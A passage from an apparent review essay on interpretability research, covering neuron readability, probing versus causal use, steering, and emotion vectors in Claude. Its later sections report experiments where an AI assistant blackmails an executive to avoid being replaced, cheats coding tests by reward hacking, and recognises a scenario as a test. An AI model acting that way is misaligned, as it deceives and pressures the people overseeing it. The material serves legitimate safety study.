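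The same goes for Cammarata's new account of the neuron for cats and cars, which the Chinese technology site 雷峰网 (Leiphone) describes in more detail in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*. Earlier researchers had relied on synthetic images built to activate the neuron as strongly as possible, and these tended to pick up whiskers and fur because the training data had so many pictures of cats and dogs. Cammarata kept the synthetic images closer to real ones and also examined what reduces the neuron's output. He concluded that it detects V shapes, including foxes' pointed faces, flames and the jets of water from a fireboat, and that round things such as balls and wheels reduce its output. A neuron for V shapes detects one coherent feature, but it groups things, such as foxes and jets of water, that are related only in outline.

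The other famous case was a circuit in which a feature for cars seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. The original paper interpreted this as the network storing the car feature among unrelated neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that nothing in the network reads that combination. According to 雷峰网, he found that the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and facing the camera, which helps recognise both cars and dogs.

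### Giving a network more or less room

An ingenious enough researcher might find a theme in any neuron, so reinterpretations of individual neurons are open to doubt. The retraining experiments are harder to dismiss. When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata reports that ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in the model's size or training data, made 99% to 100% of them easy to interpret. If the neurons had been hard to interpret because the model had too few of them, these changes should not have fixed the problem.

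He also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes, and all were broadly readable. In a small version, one neuron covers many kinds of car, while a larger version has separate neurons for specific kinds. The small network seems to save space by merging related concepts, as we would expect from Saxe and colleagues' theory, in which networks learn broad distinctions before fine ones.

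雷峰网 describes a harsher version of the test, in which Cammarata cut an early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Everything had to pass through those ten neurons because no route bypassed the layer. All ten were still interpretable. One neuron for curves and loops had replaced ten separate detectors for curves at different angles.

This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons alone doesn't cause arbitrary mixing, but it may not be the hardest test of superposition. In the toy calculation, sharing neurons helps only when features are rare. Curves occur in almost every photograph, so the calculation would predict little sharing among them anyway. The hypothesis applies better to features like individual place names, which a language model uses once in many thousands of words.

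### The Qwen3-32B estimate

For language models, the essay's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign, or pole, separately because the two often have different jobs. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. By the most generous measure in an automated project he started at OpenAI, published in 2023, about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable.

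Models and tools both changed in between, so the two figures don't show how much cleaner the networks have become. Cammarata says the 90% also depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines, so a lower threshold adds to the concepts it is counted as representing. The figure also depends on whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one concept or two. His tool also mistook some related activations for unrelated ones. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's activations seemed unrelated because they occurred just before the word "boat", and the tool had looked only at the text that came earlier. In small samples that he examined more closely, considering only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

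### Objections and replies

The essay drew strong praise and some sharp criticism. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports three of the objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. Nanda also objects that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026).

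Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, because they measure different things. A label such as "Titanic" describes roughly when a neuron is active, but not how thousands of such neurons together produce an answer. Nanda had reason to care about that gap before the essay appeared. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes his team's move away from trying to reverse-engineer networks and towards solving specific safety problems.

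Cammarata replied that some readers had taken the claims too far. He said the news had limits and was not a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. He thereby conceded a good deal to Hilton, but his concessions don't affect the narrower claim that the concepts sharing a neuron are seldom arbitrary, which is the claim relevant to premise 1. Potts's complaint that this claim was a hunch was partly justified in October, when the only figures for language models came from a preliminary audit.

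### Tests on language models

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to the essay with Cammarata among its authors. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, and grouped its activations by role. Most neurons had either a single role or one that mattered far more causally than the others, though some were "genuinely polysemantic". One Colorado neuron, for example, had a rare second role related to tornadoes.

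They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and tested whether the descriptions could predict the neuron's behaviour. A judge model given a description could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage. This test used random text for comparison, so even a vague description like "something about boats" might do quite well. A harder test used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. The simulated values reversed 73% of the recoverable damage done by removing the neuron.

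In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. A neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, scaled up or down and sometimes reversed, so if two unrelated concepts shared a neuron, its vector should contribute to both at once. In the cases they sampled, this happened about 1% of the time or less.

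One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs make it a textbook polysemantic neuron, and an automated description of when it activates did not mention the connection between them. In both cases, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. It therefore groups two concepts by the output they lead to, although they have almost nothing in common in meaning. This very small example of functional relatedness suggests that some neurons that seem arbitrary when judged by meaning group concepts by function.

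Some evidence counts against neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared the neurons of AlexNet, an image network from 2012, with its principal components, each of which usually combines many neurons. Explanations based on neurons reflected the network's function less completely and were harder for people to understand. AlexNet is older than the architectural improvements that Cammarata credits, so this result may be weak evidence about current models.

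A separate problem is that larger models need more neurons on each token, according to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a LessWrong reply by inneratom-ai (2026) that tested 23 models. Tigges and colleagues had found that they could set the weakest 92.2% of expert activations to zero while raising the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. With the same limit on error, the smallest Gemma 3 model needs 37.9% of its neurons, or about 14,000, and the largest needs 21.5%, or about 286,000. The number also rises with size in the other three families tested, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1.

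These counts don't show whether any neuron mixes unrelated concepts, so they don't weaken Cammarata's main claim. They do support Hilton's claim, because nobody could follow an explanation of one token that involved 286,000 neurons, however well each was labelled.

### What better tests could settle

The exact percentage of single-job neurons will always depend on how broadly researchers define "one thing", as well as on the model itself. inneratom-ai plan a labelling study of the 90% figure, which should show how closely someone else's labels match the original ones, but the percentage will still depend on that definition.

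An experiment could test whether the groupings are arbitrary without settling the percentage. For a neuron that responds to two kinds of text, raters could see examples of the first kind and guess which of two candidates is the second, with the wrong candidate taken from another neuron in the same layer. The raters should be right half the time if networks group concepts arbitrarily, and much more often if neurons add concepts related to those they already respond to. The raters would also need to see what the neuron adds to the output, or they would miss cases like "John".

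Recursive generalization also predicts that, during training, whatever a neuron starts responding to next should be close to something it already responds to. Researchers could check this on saved copies of a model from different stages of training. They would have to compare each copy with the one just before it, since comparing only the first and last would make "iy" and "do it yourself" look like an arbitrary pair. Cammarata says the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. A stronger test would be to predict what a neuron will respond to next before seeing it. A fairer test of superposition would be to squeeze a layer that handles rare and unrelated facts rather than curves.

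### Superposition in the residual stream

Even a clear result about neurons wouldn't settle whether superposition occurs elsewhere in a transformer. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference and partly because the residual stream needs much more compression. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 459,000 neurons all write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, so their output vectors can't all be perpendicular. The neurons could therefore be as clean as Cammarata believes while the residual stream holds many more features than it has dimensions.

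Superposition would matter most for premise 1 in the residual stream, because most of the concept directions discussed so far are there. The overlap it causes could be quite small. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.016, as calculated earlier, so a hundred unrelated features of equal strength would together interfere with the reading of another by about 0.16. That is enough to blur a weak signal, but a large overlap between related concepts, like the 0.5 between dog and wolf in the earlier example, would still stand out.

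## The difference between information a network holds and information it uses

When researchers find a concept in a network's activations, they often say that the network "uses" it. They may mean that a probe can decode the concept, that changing the concept changes the output, or that the network's normal computation runs through the concept. The claims get stronger in that order, and each has its own tests and its own typical false positive:

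| Claim | Usual test | Typical false positive |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can decode the concept | Linear probe | The probe works out the concept itself from other information |
| Changing the concept changes the output | Steering | The change pushes activations outside their normal range and triggers something that ordinary inputs never do |
| The normal computation runs through the concept | Ablation, or patching, which copies part of the activations from another run | Ablation does general damage, or patching reaches the expected answer by an unusual route |

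Premise 2 says that representations drive behaviour, so it needs the claim about normal computation.

### Probes that do the work themselves

Suppose an agent is three columns and two rows away from its goal, and its activation contains the numbers 3 and 2. A linear probe can learn to add them and output a distance of 5. The probe would be perfectly accurate even if no part of the network added the two numbers.

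A probe can also memorise which label goes with which word. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), the paper that introduced the standard check for this, trains the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels, which the network can't have learned. Barez and colleagues give the resulting measure as

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the arbitrary labels

If a probe separates animals from vehicles with 95% accuracy but also learns arbitrary labels with 90% accuracy, its selectivity, the difference between the two, is only 5 percentage points. Most of its success might come from memorising words. In the original experiments, probes on one layer of ELMo, an early language model, identified parts of speech about as accurately as probes on a random representation, but with much higher selectivity. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews similar evidence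 that a probe can extract a good deal of information even from random features.

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, used this check on probes that seemed to find the colours of objects in language models. The probes put the right colour among their top ten predictions more than 82% of the time, but by relying on how common each answer was. The check rejected six such results. But it wouldn't reject the probe that adds 3 and 2, because that probe doesn't depend on memorising labels.

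In research on plans, a probe can also take a shortcut by elimination. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) looked for information about the paths a language model hadn't chosen. In one experiment, a probe that identified the chosen path could get the unchosen one by elimination. Sion then built pairs of tasks in which the choice and the vectors for the candidate paths stayed the same while the correct unchosen path changed. A probe using only the choice and those vectors could be right at most half the time. The actual probe scored 52.1%, not clearly above chance. Sion doesn't conclude that the model lacked the information, since a different probe or layer might have revealed it.

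### Removing a concept is harder than it looks

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers on nested brackets, a task in which the useful information is known exactly. After "([{", the next closing bracket has to be "}", because it must match the bracket opened most recently. Probes could read how deeply the brackets were nested, and the attention pattern showed which opening bracket the model was about to match.

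Depth is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones, so a linear probe can calculate it from running counts whether or not the model uses it. Removing the directions for depth from the residual stream had no effect on accuracy in the harder versions of the task. Blocking the model's attention to the matching bracket lowered its accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking attention to a random position lowered it by about 1 point.

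A model may still depend on a piece of information even if ablating it barely reduces performance. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a simple example. Suppose a network stores a value y twice, as (y, y), and a probe reads the first copy. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe now fails, but a new one can read the second copy. If later layers can read the second copy, performance doesn't change, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network never used y. If they read only the first, performance collapses even though the network still holds y.

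Jiang trained new probes after such ablations, and they recovered the original accuracy in every case checked. On three tasks, Jiang then kept removing directions until no linear probe could beat chance or 100 directions had been removed. One task was to track whether a string had contained an odd number of 1s so far. On this task and one other, removing a single direction had reduced the networks' performance by at most 4.9%. Removing the larger set eliminated between 78% and 98% of their above-chance accuracy in nine of the ten combinations of these two tasks with five architectures, while removing equally many random directions eliminated less than 4%. The third task, tracking how deeply brackets were nested, gave a less clear result because removing that many random directions also did a lot of damage.

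One network solved the task even after an erasure that left a new probe at chance, which is much better evidence that it didn't need the information at that layer. Even this test can miss information that survives in a form no linear probe can read. In larger pretrained models, the erasure reduced a new probe to chance in only 4 of 16 cases.

Similarly, Sharma and colleagues' ablation shows only that the model can match brackets without those particular directions for depth and distance in the residual stream. It doesn't show that the model doesn't use them, because they also found that the directions help to determine where the model attends.

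### Steering that works for the wrong reason

A signal that can be decoded well from a network may be poor for steering it, and the reverse can also happen. *Representation Without Control* (2026) found a signal in a Gemma model for whether an earlier gain or loss had been settled or existed only on paper. The signal generalised to new prompts, but adding its direction didn't reliably change how much risk the model took. Sakata and colleagues likewise found that decoding hierarchies well in Qwen3 14B didn't bring good control.

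Nadaf found the opposite pattern using vectors extracted from prompts with worked examples, such as verbs followed by their past tenses. The study covered 12 tasks and six models. In 10 of the 72 combinations, adding a vector produced correct answers that couldn't be decoded from any layer of the unsteered run using the model's own output step. In only 3 combinations could the answers be decoded but not produced by adding the vector. A more flexible probe found the answers in five of the 10 cases where the output step had failed. Steering can work without a decodable answer because a vector can start a computation that wouldn't otherwise have taken place. Nadaf likewise interprets the vectors as instructions to perform a task rather than as answers.

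Successfully steering a model with a direction doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction. If adding a direction for fear makes a model write more fearfully, the direction can control the output, but the model might use something else when it writes about fear without steering.

Interventions can also create activations that never occur naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how easily this happens in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural activations for a concept fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, although both coordinates came from natural activations. The researchers found that three common intervention methods produced departures from the natural distribution. Some departures are harmless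 because they don't affect later layers, but others can activate pathways that play no part in the model's normal behaviour.

A neuron might switch on only when its input exceeds 6, in a model whose ordinary inputs never raise that value above 5. If a researcher intervened to raise it to 12, and the neuron then produced the expected answer, the experiment would seem to succeed, but only by activating a mechanism that the model never normally uses.

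Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways of this kind in four language models and ran about 1.4 million interventions. In one task, the model had to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase about, for example, a king. They tested several methods, including distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until swapping the activations' components along it changes the answer. When the planted pathways worked through unusually active neurons, 81% to 100% of this method's successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on those pathways.

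Checking that the edited activation is close to natural ones didn't work as a safeguard. On the pronoun task, interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway were, if anything, closer to natural activations than other successful ones. Liu and Chen learned more by forcing neurons in later layers to stay within their normal ranges and checking whether the intervention still produced the same answer.

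Under this check, at most 0.8% of successful interventions in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models depended on neurons outside their normal ranges, which is fairly reassuring. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% on a grammar task when the search had to avoid the directions most likely to be genuine. These figures may be too low, because the check can miss pathways in which each neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual.

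Another approach is to make the intervention more natural. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) moved activations along the curve or surface on which natural activations lie. This produced outputs more like the model's normal ones than moving activations in a straight line did.

### From Dallas to Austin

Researchers can make a stronger case that a model uses information by predicting which intermediate step it takes and then changing that step. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The model correctly completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". It might have identified the state as Texas and then found its capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

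To find out, they built a replacement model, in which a second network approximated the outputs of Claude's multi-layer perceptrons using a few active features at a time from a set of 30 million. They traced how these features affected one another on this prompt and grouped related ones by hand. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The Dallas features also promoted "Austin" directly, so both explanations were partly right.

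This account described the replacement model, so the researchers tested its predictions on Claude itself. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those that promote naming a capital, and Claude then named other state capitals. When the researchers inhibited the features that promote naming a capital, Claude gave answers that weren't capitals.

The researchers then took the features for California from a matching prompt about Oakland. When they inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so a memorised link between Dallas and Austin couldn't explain this answer.

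The change was large. To inhibit a feature, they set it to a negative multiple of its original value, although these features never go below zero in ordinary runs. Grant and colleagues also note that experiments by Lindsey and colleagues multiply some features by up to 15. A hidden pathway is therefore possible in principle, but it would have to lead specifically from California to its capital. The specific answer makes this a better test than one showing only that the model no longer answers "Austin".

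The method leaves out a great deal. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) tested how often a replacement model predicts the same next token as the original. They chose prompts where the original was right but not very confident, and their best replacement for a small 18-layer model matched it on 50% of them. For each prompt they study, researchers correct the remaining errors by adding terms that nobody can interpret. The outputs then match exactly, but the two models may still compute them in different ways.

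The replacement model also copies Claude's attention patterns without explaining them. It can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence, but not why Claude attended to "Dallas". Lindsey and colleagues say they gained satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. The Dallas result is good evidence that Claude takes the intermediate step on this prompt, but it doesn't show how often Claude reasons this way.

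The swap is encouraging for premise 2 because the same later computation worked with either state. Replacing Texas with something that wasn't a US state sometimes required a stronger intervention, which suggests that members of the same category fit the computation more easily. But Lindsey and colleagues replaced whole groups of features and didn't test whether Texas and California were interchangeable because of the part they have in common.

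### A key, a door and the belief–action gap

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, gave the language model gpt-oss-20b a task with an obvious intermediate step. The model had to reach a goal in a nine-by-nine grid shown as text, but a locked door blocked the way, so it first had to collect a key. At every step, the prompt showed the whole grid and whether the model had the key. The model then wrote out its reasoning and chose to go left, right, up or down. The researchers analysed 3,194 decisions from 200 attempts. For comparison, they also made the model choose each move before reasoning.

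They trained probes to estimate the agent's position, whether it held the key and whether the door was open. Together, the probes gave a probability for each possible state of the task, which the paper calls the model's belief. To infer what the model preferred, the researchers worked backwards from its choices and fitted values that made those choices as probable as possible. From these they calculated

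expected value of an action = sum over states of (probability of the state × value of the state that the action leads to)

belief–action gap = highest expected value of any action − expected value of the chosen action

Suppose the probes give a probability of 0.75 that the agent is in cell A and 0.25 that it is in cell B. Going up is worth 4 from A and 0 from B, while going right is worth 0 from A and 4 from B. The expected values are 3 for going up and 1 for going right, so if the agent goes right, the gap is 2. With perfect information about its cell, the agent could always get 4, which is 1 more than the expected value of going up. The total expected loss from going right is therefore 2 + 1 = 3.

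The main results were:

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total expected loss | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Exact location decoded | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Decoded location within one step | 95.5% | 60.8% |
| Key possession decoded | 100% | 89.5% |

The last three rows come from states that the probes hadn't seen in training. Guessing among the 39 open cells would give the exact location 2.6% of the time.

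Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with the model's belief without making that belief more precise. The results fit this, but the gap can also shrink simply because the belief becomes vaguer. In the example above, if the probes gave each cell a probability of 0.5, both actions would be worth 2, and the gap would fall from 2 to 0 even if the agent still went right.

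The inferred values also predicted the model's choices only weakly, getting 29.2% of held-out actions right before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for guessing. Because the researchers fitted the two sets of values separately, the gap may have shrunk partly because of a better fit. The probes read only the last three tokens before the action, so the model may still have represented the agent's location at earlier positions despite the drop in location decoding.

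Some other evidence for a gap is more direct. In three cases where the model walked into a wall, it correctly reported that the way was blocked when asked separately. Okcu and colleagues also stopped the model's reasoning at many points and asked it for an action. The preferred action changed 682 times, but the accuracy of the model's reports about its surroundings changed in only 14 of those cases. In 66 of 161 changes from a best move to a worse one, all six reports remained correct. Since these reports came from separate runs, the model may not have used the same information when it chose its action.

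### Editing the reasoning and editing the activations

To see what controlled the choice, Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another. The model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the action from the transplanted reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the action it had originally chosen for that prompt.

Adding one sentence that recommended the second-choice action often changed which action the model preferred. It did so every time when the action the model would eventually choose had a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred action in only 9.6% of cases.

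They then edited activations over the last 12 tokens of the reasoning. A probe on this part of the network could estimate how decided the model was, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between its estimates and the actual values. But adding a direction associated with a particular action produced that action in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as for a random direction of the same length. Replacing a few dimensions with those from another run never produced the intended action. Replacing the entire activation at all 12 tokens produced it in 20.8% of cases at the most effective layer.

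This difference is striking, but the tests weren't equally strong. An added sentence affects every layer that processes it, while an activation edit at one layer leaves the earlier reasoning available to later layers. The researchers also chose this site because they could read from it how decided the model was, which is different from which action it preferred. They say the results apply only to the edits they tried and don't rule out that the model uses these activations. The text edits show that the model follows the recommendation in its reasoning, but not which internal representations cause this.

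### When "the network uses this concept" is warranted

Suppose a study claims that gpt-oss-20b uses a representation of holding the key to choose its moves. Okcu and colleagues' probe decoded key possession with 100% accuracy before reasoning, but the prompt stated whether the agent had the key, so the probe might simply have picked up that statement. A convincing study would need to show that:

1. A probe can read key possession in new situations, and does better than the same probe with arbitrary labels and a predictor that sees only the prompt.
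2. Copying the representation from a run with the key into one without it sends the agent towards the door instead of the key. It should still avoid walls, and random changes of the same size shouldn't have this effect.
3. After an ablation, a newly trained probe can no longer tell whether the agent has the key. The agent should then have trouble choosing between the key and the door, and removing an equally large random part of the activations should do much less harm.
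4. During the successful edits, later layers behave much as they do when the agent really has the key. The effect should also survive when neurons in those layers have to stay within their normal ranges.

If the edits fail, researchers can't conclude that the model doesn't use the representation unless the same method has worked on something the model is known to use. Okcu and colleagues had no such positive control for their steering experiment.

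The argument about sub-goals also requires that the part related representations share affects behaviour. To test this, researchers would have to change only what the representations of a key and a keycard have in common, and check whether the agent's behaviour towards both objects changes.

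## How changing one concept affects related behaviour

If two concepts share part of their representation, changing one should partly change the other. Suppose a researcher adds a vector to an activation, and a later unit reads the activation along some direction of length 1. The unit's reading changes by

change = length of the added vector × its cosine similarity with the unit's direction

Changing one concept affects related concepts in proportion to how much their representations overlap, just as training on dog also raised the score for wolf. But some later units may respond only to the differences between two related concepts, so similar representations don't guarantee similar effects.

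### Building 171 emotion vectors

Emotions are a convenient test because psychologists have already measured which ones people consider similar. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", they had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence. They told the model not to use the word or its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through what the characters did, said and thought.

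The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. To get each emotion's vector, they took the average for its stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also ran emotionally neutral dialogues through the model, found the main directions along which the activations for these dialogues varied, and removed those directions from the vectors. Most of their results come from a layer about two thirds of the way through the network.

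The vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary. In one test, a user reported feeling great after taking Tylenol and asked for more. Changing one digit of the message, which raised the stated dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, made the "terrified" vector more active in the later layers.

Emotions with similar meanings had vectors with high cosine similarity, and opposites such as joy and sadness had negative ones. K-means with K set to 10 produced these clusters, which Claude then named:

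| Cluster | Emotions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Exuberant joy | 20 | blissful, excited, happy |
| Peaceful contentment | 9 | calm, patient, safe |
| Compassionate gratitude | 15 | hopeful, loving, thankful |
| Competitive pride | 9 | proud, smug, vengeful |
| Playful amusement | 2 | amused, playful |
| Depleted disengagement | 15 | bored, sleepy, resigned |
| Vigilant suspicion | 3 | paranoid, suspicious, vigilant |
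| Hostile anger | 25 | angry, hostile, stubborn |
| Fear and overwhelm | 41 | afraid, nervous, surprised |
| Despair and shame | 32 | desperate, sad, nostalgic |

The direction along which the vectors varied most accounted for 26% of the variation, and the next for 15%. For the 45 emotions also rated by people in an older study, position along the first direction had a correlation of 0.81 with valence (how pleasant an emotion is), and position along the second had a correlation of 0.66 with arousal (how intense or activated it is). Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this very surprising, and expect that a simple embedding model might show much the same structure.

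A replication supports these findings. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) applied the same method to Gemma 2 27B, a model not trained to act as an assistant. The correlation with human valence ratings was 0.72, though the model's token embeddings alone gave 0.48. The correlation with arousal reached 0.67, but only in late layers and with all 171 emotions included, so Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated. About a third of the cluster assignments changed when k-means started from different random points. Claude wrote the stories for this study too, so the agreement may partly reflect how Claude writes about emotions.

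The same emotion can also have more than one direction. In dialogues, Sofroniew and colleagues found one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotions and another for the other party's. The two vectors for a given emotion were nearly perpendicular, although the emotions were arranged similarly within each set. By the formula above, adding the vector for the speaker's anger would barely affect a unit that responds to the other party's anger.

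### How steering affects related words and preferences

Sofroniew and colleagues tested how far the effect of an emotion vector spreads by adding it while the model completed sentences. When the prompt asked how an unspecified man felt, each vector made its own emotion word more likely and the other emotion words less likely. When the prompt asked how the model itself felt, related words often became more likely too. Adding "loving" raised the probability of "happy", "proud" and "inspired", while adding "desperate" raised the probability of "angry", "guilty", "afraid" and "nervous".

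The difference may arise because the probabilities of all possible next words add up to 1. An emotion word is very likely to follow "He feels", so a rise in one takes probability from the others. When asked about itself, the unsteered model said it felt "engaged and attentive", which left more probability for several emotion words to gain together. A related concept can therefore become more active without its word becoming more likely, if that word competes with the steered concept's word for the same place.

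The pattern was clearer for preferences. The researchers listed 64 activities, from explaining science in simple terms to defrauding elderly people, and had the model choose between every pair, presented in both orders. They converted the 4,032 choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Activities tended to score higher the more active the "blissful" vector was while the model read about them (r = 0.71), and lower the more active the "hostile" vector was (r = −0.74).

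They then steered the model while it read half of the activities. Adding the "blissful" vector raised the Elo ratings of those activities by an average of 212 points, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an option with a 212-point lead wins about 77% of the time. Across 35 emotion vectors, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with how well the vector's activity had predicted preferences before steering.

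How well an emotion predicted preferences depended largely on its valence (r = 0.76). Pleasant emotions with different meanings therefore tended to push preferences in the same direction. We would expect this if the preference computation uses a component that these emotions share, so the result supports premise 2.

The size of the effect is harder to interpret. The added vectors were half as long as a typical activation (a strength of 0.5), which could make the model misread the prompt. Asked to describe defrauding elderly people under "blissful" steering, the model called it a "delightful and heartwarming activity" at a strength of 0.3. At 0.5, it wrote about spreading happiness and no longer mentioned fraud. Some of the 212 points may therefore come from the model misreading the activity rather than from a stronger preference for it.

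### Desperation, calm and cheating

The experiments on misbehaviour used much weaker steering, at no more than a tenth of the typical length. In one, the model played Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learned from emails that another AI system was about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The researchers measured how often the model used the affair to blackmail the executive.

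In the other, the model had to write code to pass a set of tests, but no honest solution could pass them all. One task required a function that added up a list of numbers within a time limit too short for any method that works on all lists. The test lists all had evenly spaced numbers, so the model could cheat with a formula that works only for such lists. Exploiting a flaw in the tests instead of doing the intended task is called reward hacking.

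Sofroniew and colleagues report these rates:

| | Unsteered | Towards desperate | Away from desperate | Towards calm | Away from calm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail, strength 0.05 | 22% | 72% | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| Cheating on the list task, strength 0.05 | 30% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Cheating on all seven coding tasks, strength 0.1 | not given | about 70% | about 5% | about 10% | about 65% |

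Without steering, the "desperate" vector became more active as the model repeatedly failed the tests and considered cheating, and less active once the cheat had worked. The steering results suggest that the vector's activity contributes to the cheating.

The effects of other emotions on blackmail don't follow the clusters. "Desperate" and "sad" are both in the despair cluster, but adding "sad" made blackmail less likely. So did adding "happy", which is far from "sad" in meaning. Adding "desperate" had made the word "nervous" more likely in the earlier test, yet subtracting "nervous" made blackmail more likely, apparently because the model showed fewer moral reservations. Adding a little "angry" increased blackmail, but adding a lot reduced it, because the model exposed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage.

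These differences make it unlikely that steering increases blackmail simply by disturbing the model, since equally artificial changes reduced it. They also show that blackmail doesn't depend mainly on what "desperate" and "sad" have in common. Two vectors can be close overall and still differ in the component that a behaviour depends on, as with "hot" and "cold" in the earlier example. So we can't assume that the effects of steering follow valence for every behaviour, even though they did in the preference experiment.

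It's also unclear how the vectors produce these effects. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026), which found emotions arranged in a circle in three smaller models, proposes that emotion steering works by making certain words more likely, which then changes the model's behaviour. This may well be part of the explanation, but the words needn't be emotional. When Sofroniew and colleagues added the "desperate" vector in the list task, the model cheated while its written reasoning showed no sign of desperation. Subtracting the "calm" vector produced just as much cheating, but with outbursts in capital letters.

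The blackmail figures come from an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the final version recognised the scenario as a test so often that it did not blackmail anyone. According to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a shorter account of the research, the released model rarely behaves this way. Sofroniew and colleagues add that many other representations must contribute to both behaviours, and that the vectors probably still contain some quirks of the stories used to make them.

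A vector is active when its emotion is relevant to the current or upcoming words, whoever the emotion belongs to, so the researchers warn against reading the vectors as the model's moods. For example, the "afraid" vector is active when Claude writes a story about a frightened character. The researchers looked for a lasting emotional state belonging to the assistant and didn't find one, though their methods could have missed it. They use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of behaviour modelled on those of people, and say that their results do not show that the model feels anything.

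*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that even this term goes too far, because an emotion in an animal reorganises attention, the speed of decisions and motivation, whereas the vectors in Claude only modulate its output. This objection is about what to call the vectors and doesn't change their measured effects on cheating and blackmail.

### From insecure code to general malice

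Steering changes activations for a single run, but training changes the weights, so it can affect every later run. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general.

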